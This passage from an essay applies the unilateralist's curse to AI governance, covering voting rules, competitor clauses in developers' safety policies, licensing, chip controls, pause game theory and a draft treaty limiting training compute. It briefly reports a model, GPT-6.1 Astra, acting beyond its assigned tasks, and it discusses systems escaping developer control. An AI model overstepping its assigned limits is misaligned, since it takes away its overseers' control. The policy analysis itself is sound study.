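Letting an arbitrary member decide brings nearly half of the improvement that full sharing would bring. A majority vote brings more than nine-tenths of it and requires only a yes or no from each member. But the vote's advantage shrinks when members tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance in their errors is common to all five, a majority wrongly approves a project with a true value of −1 about 11% of the time, which is not much better than the 16% for one person deciding alone.

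The comparison leaves out the imagined vote, which depends on how well actors can guess one another's views. In this model, an actor that knows only its own favourable estimate should expect the others' estimates to be favourable too, so it would always imagine winning the vote. The rule restrains only an actor that has some evidence of what the others think and can recognise that it is unusually optimistic.

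### Who gets a vote

The natural voters are the actors who could launch the project, because they are fairly easy to identify, but Bostrom and colleagues give arguments for including other people. If two of three capable actors favour a project that would affect millions of others, almost all of whom think it harmful, a two-to-one vote among the three seems a poor way to settle the matter.

The other argument is that the capable actors have partly selected themselves. Suppose twenty organisations consider developing the means to carry out a project with a true value of −1, and each estimates that value independently. About three will judge the project worthwhile. If only those three develop the means, a vote among capable actors approves the project 3–0, although the original twenty would have rejected it 17–3.

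There is also an argument for limiting a vote to those who agree to be bound by it. For example, four of five nations that could each cool the planet might agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to cool the planet whatever the result. It seems unfair to let the fifth nation influence the others' choices without accepting any limit on its own, and excluding it would give nations a reason to agree to be bound.

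Bostrom and colleagues leave the dispute open. It arises partly because a single vote is expected to settle both factual disagreements and conflicts of interest. If the actors disagree only about facts, the best voters are competent people whose errors are independent, whether or not they could launch the project. If people's interests clash, as in Weitzman's geoengineering model, those who would bear the effects have a claim to vote even if they know little about the technology. Advanced AI raises both kinds of disagreement, and a vote limited to developers would be a poor way to settle either.

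### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Molecular biologists faced a unilateralist situation in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the experiments the group found most worrying, such as giving bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or adding genes from tumour viruses. Any laboratory with the right skills could have ignored the request.

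According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and broadly agreed on conditions for resuming the work. Riskier experiments would need stronger containment, and the most dangerous would be postponed. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

The biologists did not follow any of the five rules exactly. They stopped first, then pooled their evidence and reached a consensus, and only later had an institution they could all defer to. Stopping first mattered because nobody could settle the question by going ahead while the moratorium held. The pause was also short and required little sacrifice. The technique had no commercial products yet, the leading laboratories knew one another, and many of those able to do the experiments were among the people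 asking for delay.

Critics at the time objected to who had made the decisions at Asilomar. Most of the participants were scientists, many of whom wanted to do the research, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they had made public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at its universities for several months while a panel of residents studied it. The panel recommended letting the research continue with some extra safeguards. These laypeople reached nearly the same answer as the experts, but only after the experts had set most of the terms.

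The harms the biologists feared did not appear, and regulators relaxed the guidelines within a few years. That doesn't make the moratorium a mistake, because it delayed some experiments by less than a year at a time when nobody knew how dangerous they were.

### The rules applied to AI developers

Pooling evidence is harder for AI developers than it was for the biologists, because what a company knows about the dangers of its models overlaps with what it knows about building them. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment for this reason. Outside evaluators could share conclusions between companies without sharing the methods, but they can't correct an error that every company and evaluator makes.

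The nearest equivalent of the tallest-decides rule would be to let a single regulator decide for all developers. A regulator chosen for its competence would avoid the arbitrariness of choosing by height, and it would not belong to a self-selected group of optimists. However, unless it took advice, its judgment would be only about as accurate as a single estimate. Developers could instead defer to existing law, but no one country's law covers all nine leading developers.

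A real vote among those nine would require each to obey a result that might cost it billions of dollars, and the rules were meant to settle only honest disagreement. An imagined vote requires less of them, and developers now have better evidence about how it would go than they did a few years ago. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Pachocki proposes that developers measure progress by perplexity, a standard gauge of how well a model predicts text. Amodei has called for a slower pace too. A developer that wanted to race ahead without new safeguards could guess that at least two of its main rivals would vote against doing so.

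In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* set out a fuller version of the proposal, in which developers would pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor the models. OpenAI accepts that interpreting such standards will always take some judgement. If each company judged its own safeguards, the one with the most favourable opinion of them would pass the threshold first, and the unilateralist's curse would still apply. The proposal therefore needs a common judge to apply the common standards.

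### Safety policies that refer to competitors

Frontier developers already have written rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous, and those rules refer to what other developers do. Like the principle of conformity, they make one actor's choice depend on the group, but they have the actor defer to a different member of it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical" levels and requires safeguards for each. A clause on marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what others have already created, covers the case in which another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, subject to four conditions:

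- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

This text dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out there, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

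Anthropic changed its policy more radically. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

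Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still includes this reasoning. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not yet happened but seems likely enough to prepare for.

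The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use stolen models to cause a catastrophe, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and reports that outsiders review. These measures are substantial, but they do not include a promise to stop if the research fails.

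*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, although GovAI's first reaction to the update was rather negative. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion of the change, objects that the old text clearly presented the promise as unconditional. The commenter argues that if Anthropic had always meant the promise to depend on its rivals, it could have said so.

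### How the lowest standard spreads

Suppose five developers each judge how strong safeguards need to be, on a scale where the right answer is 70. Their judgements are correct on average, with a typical error of 10 points, so they might be about 58, 65, 70, 75 and 82. If each developer follows its own judgement, one is much too lax, but the average is 70. If the other four are allowed to drop to just above the least cautious developer's level, all five can end up at about 58 or 59.

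This can be worse than the original curse, in which one mistaken actor launches a project while the others keep their own standards. Here everyone follows the least cautious judgement. Adding developers makes the problem worse, because the lowest of ten such judgements would typically be about 55.

OpenAI's second condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, may not prevent this, because a company could honestly meet it. If criminals can already use a rival's badly protected model, a second model with the same weakness gives them little more. Each further company can make the same argument with a stronger case. If four companies do so and the rival then repairs its model, criminals can still use the other four.

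The argument is weaker for harm that a model causes by itself. A model that acts beyond its assigned tasks, as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did, adds its own chance of an accident no matter how many faulty models other companies run. Each company's addition looks small beside its rivals' risk, but the additions accumulate, as they do in a race. A competitor clause limited to misuse would be easier to defend than OpenAI's, which covers any dangerous ability the framework tracks.

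Clauses about competitors can also raise standards. According to GovAI, Anthropic promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and it can adopt them at similar cost. Anthropic has also made what it calls "competitor-contingent" commitments to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. This is a reasonable way to offer cooperation without taking on all the disadvantages of a rival's refusal.

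A pledge that depends on every other developer complying is weak because any one of them can cancel it. If eight other developers each had an independent 90% chance of complying, all eight would comply only 43% of the time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* applies the same objection to an earlier Anthropic offer to slow down if every rival did, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The objection would be much weaker if the pledge depended on most leading developers complying, since no single developer could then cancel it. Similarly, tying a competitor clause to the median developer would stop one lax company from lowering the standard for everyone. This would be closer to a majority vote, though it would still fail if most developers made the same mistake.

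The companies have not always done what their clauses allow. OpenAI says that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

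These decisions suggest that a company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks, but they are weaker evidence of a lasting policy. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic could check the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The newsletter still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed the delay in its investor prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

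### Ellsberg and the record of unilateral action

Bostrom and colleagues raise the most obvious objection to the principle of conformity themselves. It is not at all clear, they write, that the world would be better off if people had always followed it, since much of what people now recognise as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had decided by imagining a vote among them, he would have had to keep quiet.

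Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies. People may remember unilateral successes better than failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more dramatic. A wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg, since many outsiders would have wanted to read the papers. And even if unilateral action has done more good than harm, the curse may still be real, because past societies may have been so deferential to authority that a push towards acting alone brought them closer to the right balance. They suggest that science has since lost much of this deference, because it now awards prizes for originality and for being first.

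The reply about the electorate is the weakest, because anyone allowed to choose the voters after the event can justify almost any leak. A better reply is that Ellsberg's colleagues may have stayed silent out of fear of punishment. Ellsberg himself faced charges carrying up to 115 years in prison. Restraint is informative in the curse because those who hold back are assumed to have judged the project harmful. Officials who could lose their careers or go to prison for leaking have another reason to hold back, so their silence is much weaker evidence that leaking would be harmful. The principle does not require a potential leaker to count silence that comes from fear as a vote against leaking.

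David Hornbein goes further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong. He points out that the 2013 version of the paper acknowledged that the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and that the 2016 version omits this example. He adds Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. He argues that the urge to conform, loyalty to friends, punishment, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything already discourage such people, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. He wants people who argue for holding back to name the specific harm they fear.

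The principle concerns people who disagree honestly about the common good, so several of Hornbein's examples fall outside it. A commenter on the post makes this point about Galileo and Ellsberg, whose opponents had other values or something to hide, and it applies even more clearly to Schindler and Tubman. Another of his heroes, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, is famous for his restraint in 1983, when he judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Semmelweis is the hardest case for the principle, because his colleagues were mostly sincere but wrong.

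Hornbein allows that some fields, such as weapons technology, call for special caution. He thinks that people in those fields generally understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The horsepox synthesis counts against this view, because the scientists who carried it out defended it as a public benefit. So do companies that say they build dangerous AI for humanity's sake. Hornbein is still right to ask for specific harms. If someone cites the curse without saying what could go wrong, that is a reason to recheck the estimate of a project's value, but not enough reason to abandon the project.

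Other commenters dispute whether the past is a fair guide. One argues that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some future inventions could end human history. Another replies that every age has thought its own technologies uniquely dangerous. A third proposes a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", arguing that a group's combined judgement is better when its members have formed their views independently.

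### Armstrong's reply and the spread of opinion

Armstrong thinks institutions already limit the curse in many fields. He connects this view with an argument named after the statesman Edmund Burke, that traditions and institutions hold collective wisdom about what tends to go wrong. Courts, markets, politics and universities do not need every participant to reason well. They often set biased people against one another and still get useful results, so teaching each participant to conform could even make these institutions work less well.

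Armstrong makes an exception of rare, extreme disasters partly because they leave little data, so people have to rely on theories, and different theories lead to very different estimates. In the model, a wider spread of estimates makes the curse worse. If ten actors consider a project with a value of −3 and their errors have a standard deviation of 1, at least one of them launches it only 1.3% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, at least one does so about half the time. Armstrong's objection therefore limits where people need the principle more than it refutes it.

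### When anyone should be free to go ahead

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz gave a more exact way to decide between freedom and joint approval. They compared a polyarchy, in which a project goes ahead if any evaluator approves it, with a hierarchy, in which every level must approve it. Investors form a polyarchy, because a founder whom one investor turns down can try another. A manager and a director form a hierarchy when an employee's plan needs approval from both.

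Suppose there are two evaluators, and each independently approves a given project with probability p. The chance that at least one approves is 2p − p², and the chance that both do is p². The polyarchy is therefore more likely to go ahead by 2p(1 − p), for good and bad projects alike. It does better overall if the extra good projects are worth more than the extra bad ones cost:

g × G × p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − g) × B × p₂(1 − p₂)

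Here g is the share of projects that are good, G is what a good one gains and B is what a bad one loses. The evaluators approve a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂. If they are right 80% of the time about both kinds of project, the terms in p are equal and cancel. Polyarchy is then better whenever the average project is worth doing.

With five such evaluators, a majority vote becomes a third option:

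| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five approves | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| At least three approve | 94% | 6% |
| All five approve | 33% | 0.03% |

Letting anyone go ahead beats a majority vote only if the total value of the good projects is more than about eleven times the total loss from the bad ones. This can happen in business. If one start-up in ten succeeds and gains a hundred times what a failure loses, the ratio is about 11 to 1, just enough to justify letting any single investor back a company. Hornbein's mavericks fit the same pattern, because a wrong theory usually does little harm and a right one can be very valuable.

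The ratio reverses when failures do far more harm than successes do good. If 95% of projects are good but each bad one does a thousand times as much harm as a good one does good, the harm outweighs the gains by about 53 to 1. Requiring all five approvals is then the best of the three rules, even though it blocks two-thirds of good projects and lets any one evaluator veto a project.

Different decisions by the same AI developer can therefore call for different rules. A company can withdraw an ordinary product built on a well-understood model, which limits the loss, so there is little reason to put its release to a joint vote. It cannot recall published weights or be sure of containing a system that escapes its control, so the case for joint approval is much stronger for the most capable models. People will still disagree about how large B is, and the developer with the lowest estimate of the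 danger will also be least willing to accept joint approval.

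## Fewer actors and binding agreements

Joint approval stops one actor from deciding for everybody on the basis of a mistaken judgement. Another remedy is to have fewer actors who can decide alone. If a project's true value is −1, reducing the number of independent actors from ten to three cuts the chance of a mistaken launch from 82% to 40%.

| Independent actors | Launch of a project at −2 | Launch of a project at −1 | Launch of a project at +1 |
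|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 11% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 7% | 40% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 29% | 97% |
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 84% |

In this model, cutting the number of developers from ten to three prevents very few good projects, because one of the three will launch nearly every good project anyway. But there is still a two-in-five chance that at least one of them would launch a moderately harmful system, and two developers are enough for a race.

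The table also assumes that the actors who remain are a random selection. Suppose that ten actors have each estimated the value of a project whose true value is −1, and seven of them drop out. The chance of a launch stays at 82% if the seven most pessimistic leave, because the most optimistic actor remains, but it falls to about one in 75,000 if the seven most optimistic leave.

Appeals for voluntary restraint mostly persuade people who are already cautious, so the less cautious tend to carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody stopped the rest of the world, they expect the next developer would need a couple of years to catch up.

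### Licences, chips and mergers

Under a licensing system, a developer needs a government's permission before it trains or releases a model above some level of capability. Just as many companies may want to build, but none can proceed on its own judgment alone. Suppose a regulator's estimate is as error-prone as a developer's. With ten developers and a true value of −1, there is an 82% chance that at least one applies and a 16% chance that the regulator wrongly approves, so the chance that both happen is 13%. This holds only if the regulator stands by its first refusal. If it made a fresh estimate for every application, the chance would be 23%.

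The US government has already restricted access to some frontier models in 2026. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). By August the White House planned to vet frontier models before their wide release, and Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test them. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, but noted that no formal agreement required anyone to slow down.

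A licence binds only developers within the issuing government's jurisdiction. If American regulators stopped the five largest developers but the four Chinese developers close behind them continued, the chance of a mistaken launch whose true value is −1 would fall from 79% to 50%, assuming independent errors.

Controls on advanced chips can restrict AI developers even in countries that have signed no agreement. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Governments that control one of these steps can limit who gets enough chips for a large training run.

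However, this control weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer would need about 1/243 as much after five years, so a fixed limit on chips delays other developers but does not exclude them permanently.

Developers could also merge, but how much this helps depends on who decides inside the merged company. If ten developers merged and acted on the average of their estimates, they would wrongly launch a project with a true value of −1 less than 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent, and about 9% of the time if half the variance in their errors were shared. If the new chief executive decided alone, the company would wrongly launch it 16% of the time.

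Governments could reduce the number of actors to one by putting all frontier work into a joint international project. Scher and colleagues reject this as a starting point because they think nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe. They do list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending a moratorium.

### What concentration costs

Each of these measures gives somebody more power. Scher and colleagues warn that if a private company builds superintelligence on the present course, one to ten people might control it. A licensing system with three licence holders would do little to change that, and a single project could make it worse, since no rival could offset its power. OpenAI's founders worried about this concentration of power even when it was a small nonprofit.

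Shared control by several governments would help, but if a project needs every partner's consent, a single objection can stop it from correcting a mistake.

Concentration also removes outside checks. Ten developers whose errors only partly overlap will rarely all favour a harmful project, so at least one will usually have a reason to object, and its staff can do so publicly, using a working model as evidence. A single project has only internal critics, whom its managers can overrule or dismiss. Evaluators with independent access could restore some of the outside checks, but they would need the right to publish, since a monopoly has no competitors who might expose its faults.

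### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Having fewer developers does little to reduce rivalry among those that remain. An agreement can address that rivalry if the parties want to keep the agreement. Sceptics argue that the parties would never want to, because each state does better by racing, no matter what the other does.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes this with a model of two states that each choose once between pausing and racing. The May preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

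A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, its system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses builds more slowly and, if it still wins, builds safely. A safe victory is worth 1. The loser of a safe contest gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and equals 1 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both states C, so a C of 3 means that a catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good. A state's expected payoff is

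P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is the chance that its own system is safe and r is the chance that its rival's is. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and C is 3. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5. How much racing helps depends on how uncertain the technology is. With the lower uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues use, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time, which is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or 0.33. The four possible payoffs are:

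| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| State races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Neither state gains by breaking a joint pause, but neither wants to pause while the other races. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, and it is one of four "strategic worlds" in their model. Their formulas give these ranges for C, if the winner takes everything:

| World | What the states do | Example |
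|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, C below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race | Equal states, C from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever they expect | Equal states, C above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Leader with an 88% chance of winning an even contest, C from 1.4 to 3.6 |

A moratorium therefore serves each state's own interest once C is high enough. The required C is lower if losing is less terrible or success is less certain. A joint pause can hold once C reaches 1.6, and this threshold falls to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage drops from 1 to 0.7 or if the uncertainty doubles. Tan's two states ignore the size of the catastrophe because each assumes the other will deploy, whereas here a state that pauses makes catastrophe less likely.

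The Subversion world complicates the case for export controls. Controls that widen the leader's advantage make it easier for the leader to pause alone. In these examples, it would do so at a C of 1.4 instead of 8.9. But the follower would join the pause only at a C above 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two are equal. A government that hopes to use its lead for diplomacy may therefore find its rival less willing to join a pause.

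A C of 1.6 is a low bar if catastrophe means extinction. A government that believed the risk was 15% would easily clear it, so if governments are racing anyway, they probably doubt the risk or distrust each other. Doubt raises the bar considerably. If a state thinks racing carries only a 1% risk but would bring the same gain in speed, a catastrophe would have to be about 38 times as bad as victory is good for a joint pause between equal states to hold.

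Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. The trend is less steady than they suggest, since Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, in January 2025.

The pause in their model is also mild, since one of the two states still goes on to build superintelligence, with no risk at all. The result shows that two rivals might agree to go slowly and carefully if care were certain to work, but it is little evidence of whether they would agree never to build. Roussel and colleagues also expect more players to shrink the range in which a moratorium is rational.

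### Promises that depend on each other

In the Trust world, a state needs some assurance about its rival, but not certainty. With the payoffs above, it should pause as long as it thinks the rival is less than about 52% likely to race. A conditional pledge ("we will stop if you do") can lower expectations of racing. The state making the pledge loses little if the rival refuses, and the rival no longer has to fear stopping alone.

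Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* describes such a scheme for companies. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops certain work and then tells the others, who also stop related work. They resume only after analysing the danger and putting safeguards in place.

Under this scheme the most worrying test result decides for everyone, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Each additional developer therefore raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of nine developers had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there would be a 37% chance of at least one needless pause. That risk is tolerable if the joint analysis takes weeks, but a serious drawback if it takes years.

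Companies that agree to slow down together also risk breaking competition law, which exists to stop rivals from limiting output. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A law requiring the slowdown would settle whether it is legal.

States have no court to enforce their pledges, so they rely on checking one another. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that inspectors can watch, but military and civilian AI often run on the same chips and do the same things. An inspector with enough access to tell them apart would also learn a great deal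 about a country's army and economy.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would adopt common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to make military systems visibly different from civilian ones. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments would pay more for compliant products and might shut noncompliant ones out of the market. The proposal is more practical than a universal treaty, but it addresses only the danger from military systems. A commercial model that escaped its developer's control would be a threat even if everybody could see that it was civilian.

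The more countries whose consent a treaty needs, the more likely it is that one of them will block it, even if they all mean well. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, took effect in 1970 without France or China, which both joined in 1992. A treaty that can start with some members and attract the rest later is much harder to block, but its members have to deal with the countries that stay outside.

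### A draft treaty on training

The most detailed proposal of this kind is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on training above a set amount of computation, and MIRI's draft adds provisions for enforcing one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the draft's fifteen articles.

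Under the draft, developers could freely do training runs below 10²² FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could halt a run that alarmed them. Larger runs would be illegal. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-5 took about 66 times the maximum compute allowed, and training Kimi K2.5 took about six times. People could keep using existing models.

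To make the limits enforceable, states would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would take a week to reach the level at which monitoring starts and two years to reach the maximum allowed.

States would also restrict research into better training methods. The drafters say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but necessary here. If training methods kept becoming three times more efficient each year, then in five years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, nearly four times the estimate for GPT-5. Scher and colleagues think inspection is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research.

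The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that decides unanimously, and other countries would join later. Members could use export controls and sanctions against holdouts. As a last resort, they could use targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. Members would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving.

Requiring two approvals for each run reduces the risk from the unilateralist's curse. If each country's inspectors wrongly approved a dangerous run 16% of the time, independently, both would do so only about 2.5% of the time. But unanimity works badly for enforcement, because the council also approves surprise inspections and a member under suspicion could block one. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries keep using their own intelligence services and letting members act on credible evidence of a violation,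 subject to the council's later review.

### Objections to the treaty

Scher and colleagues acknowledge many drawbacks of their proposal. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to track chips and researchers. They argue that racing is worse on nearly every count. That conclusion depends on their belief that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic, and a reader who puts the risk at 1% would weigh these drawbacks differently.

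Many critics think that powerful states break treaties when it suits them. Russia broke its 1994 promise to respect Ukraine's borders, and the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme in breach of a convention it had signed. Defenders reply that treaties can delay even a state determined to cheat. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and first tested a bomb in 2006. A delay that long would be valuable with AI, but only if cheating were about as hard to hide as a nuclear programme.

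Hiding AI development may well be easier than hiding uranium enrichment, which needs specialised plants, because a government could spread ordinary servers among many buildings. Scher, in a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. The objection that countries could cheat in secret is weak today because very large clusters use so much power that they are hard to conceal. It gets stronger with each improvement in training methods, which is the drafters' reason for restricting research.

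If cheating is possible, careful companies could obey the treaty while a secret state programme continued, leaving development to the least scrupulous. The outcome would be the same as when the seven most pessimistic actors drop out. The danger depends on how far the secret programme could get alone, because it would have to make its own discoveries, like any follower whose leaders had stopped.

Some safety researchers oppose a long halt for another reason. They think the best way to learn how to control advanced AI is to study models somewhat more capable than today's under close supervision, and that a ban on research would slow this work too. They prefer a controlled slowdown, in which an international body would allow each step only after developers had shown they could manage the previous one. Both approaches would need the same chip tracking and inspections, so the two camps disagree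 mainly about what to permit once those controls work and whether an agreement could last for decades.

The threat of force is the least credible part of the draft. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same volume as Vaynman and Volpe, argues that AGI will not free any country from the fear of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, nobody could safely bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed state. But his argument also supports a moratorium, because a country protected by its own nuclear weapons loses less by reaching AGI second, which makes a pause easier to sustain.

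By contrast, Kreps, the volume's first contributor, thinks the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another's progress. In her view, a faster and more open race might be safer, and a moratorium would prolong the dangerous period. Reliable inspections would also remove much of the uncertainty, so her argument counts mainly against a pause that nobody can verify.

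### The steps of 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no political will existed for their agreement, and that statement still stood when a conference published their paper in July 2026. They proposed that the two powers start with smaller steps. The powers would first make a joint promise, such as not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and begin tracking chips within their own borders. Next, they would open secure channels between officials and warn each other of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate verifiable limits.

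Employees of the AI companies made the first large public request that year. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its signatories said that every company and country was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They numbered 1,171 at one count and 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about the statement, and included Amodei and Pachocki. They asked for the ability to slow down later and did not call for a pause. As a step towards an agreement, the statement matters mostly because it let each company's staff see how many people at the other companies agreed with them.

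Amodei's position also changed. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he urged governments to act faster. The Decoder described his plan as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies. The three steps he proposed in September added coordination with authoritarian states.

On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Only one of Amodei's three steps, the promise to admit evaluators, needs no agreement with anyone else, and Altman made the same promise. Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration, and Trump soon rejected a slowdown.

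The two governments did not go as far. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November. The channel matches part of the second stage of MIRI's plan. It could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit anyone's AI training.

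Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September. It is voluntary and deals with internal controls, auditors and board oversight. It covers the five largest developers but none of the Chinese developers that trail them.

In December the companies that signed the accord set deadlines for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they will meet minimum standards for internal controls and "aim" to have board committees review their compliance. These are useful precautions against a model that acts beyond its instructions. But each company hires its own auditor, none can be fined for falling short, and the commitments don't limit how fast a company may develop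 AI. The accord doesn't reduce the number of capable actors or slow the race between them.

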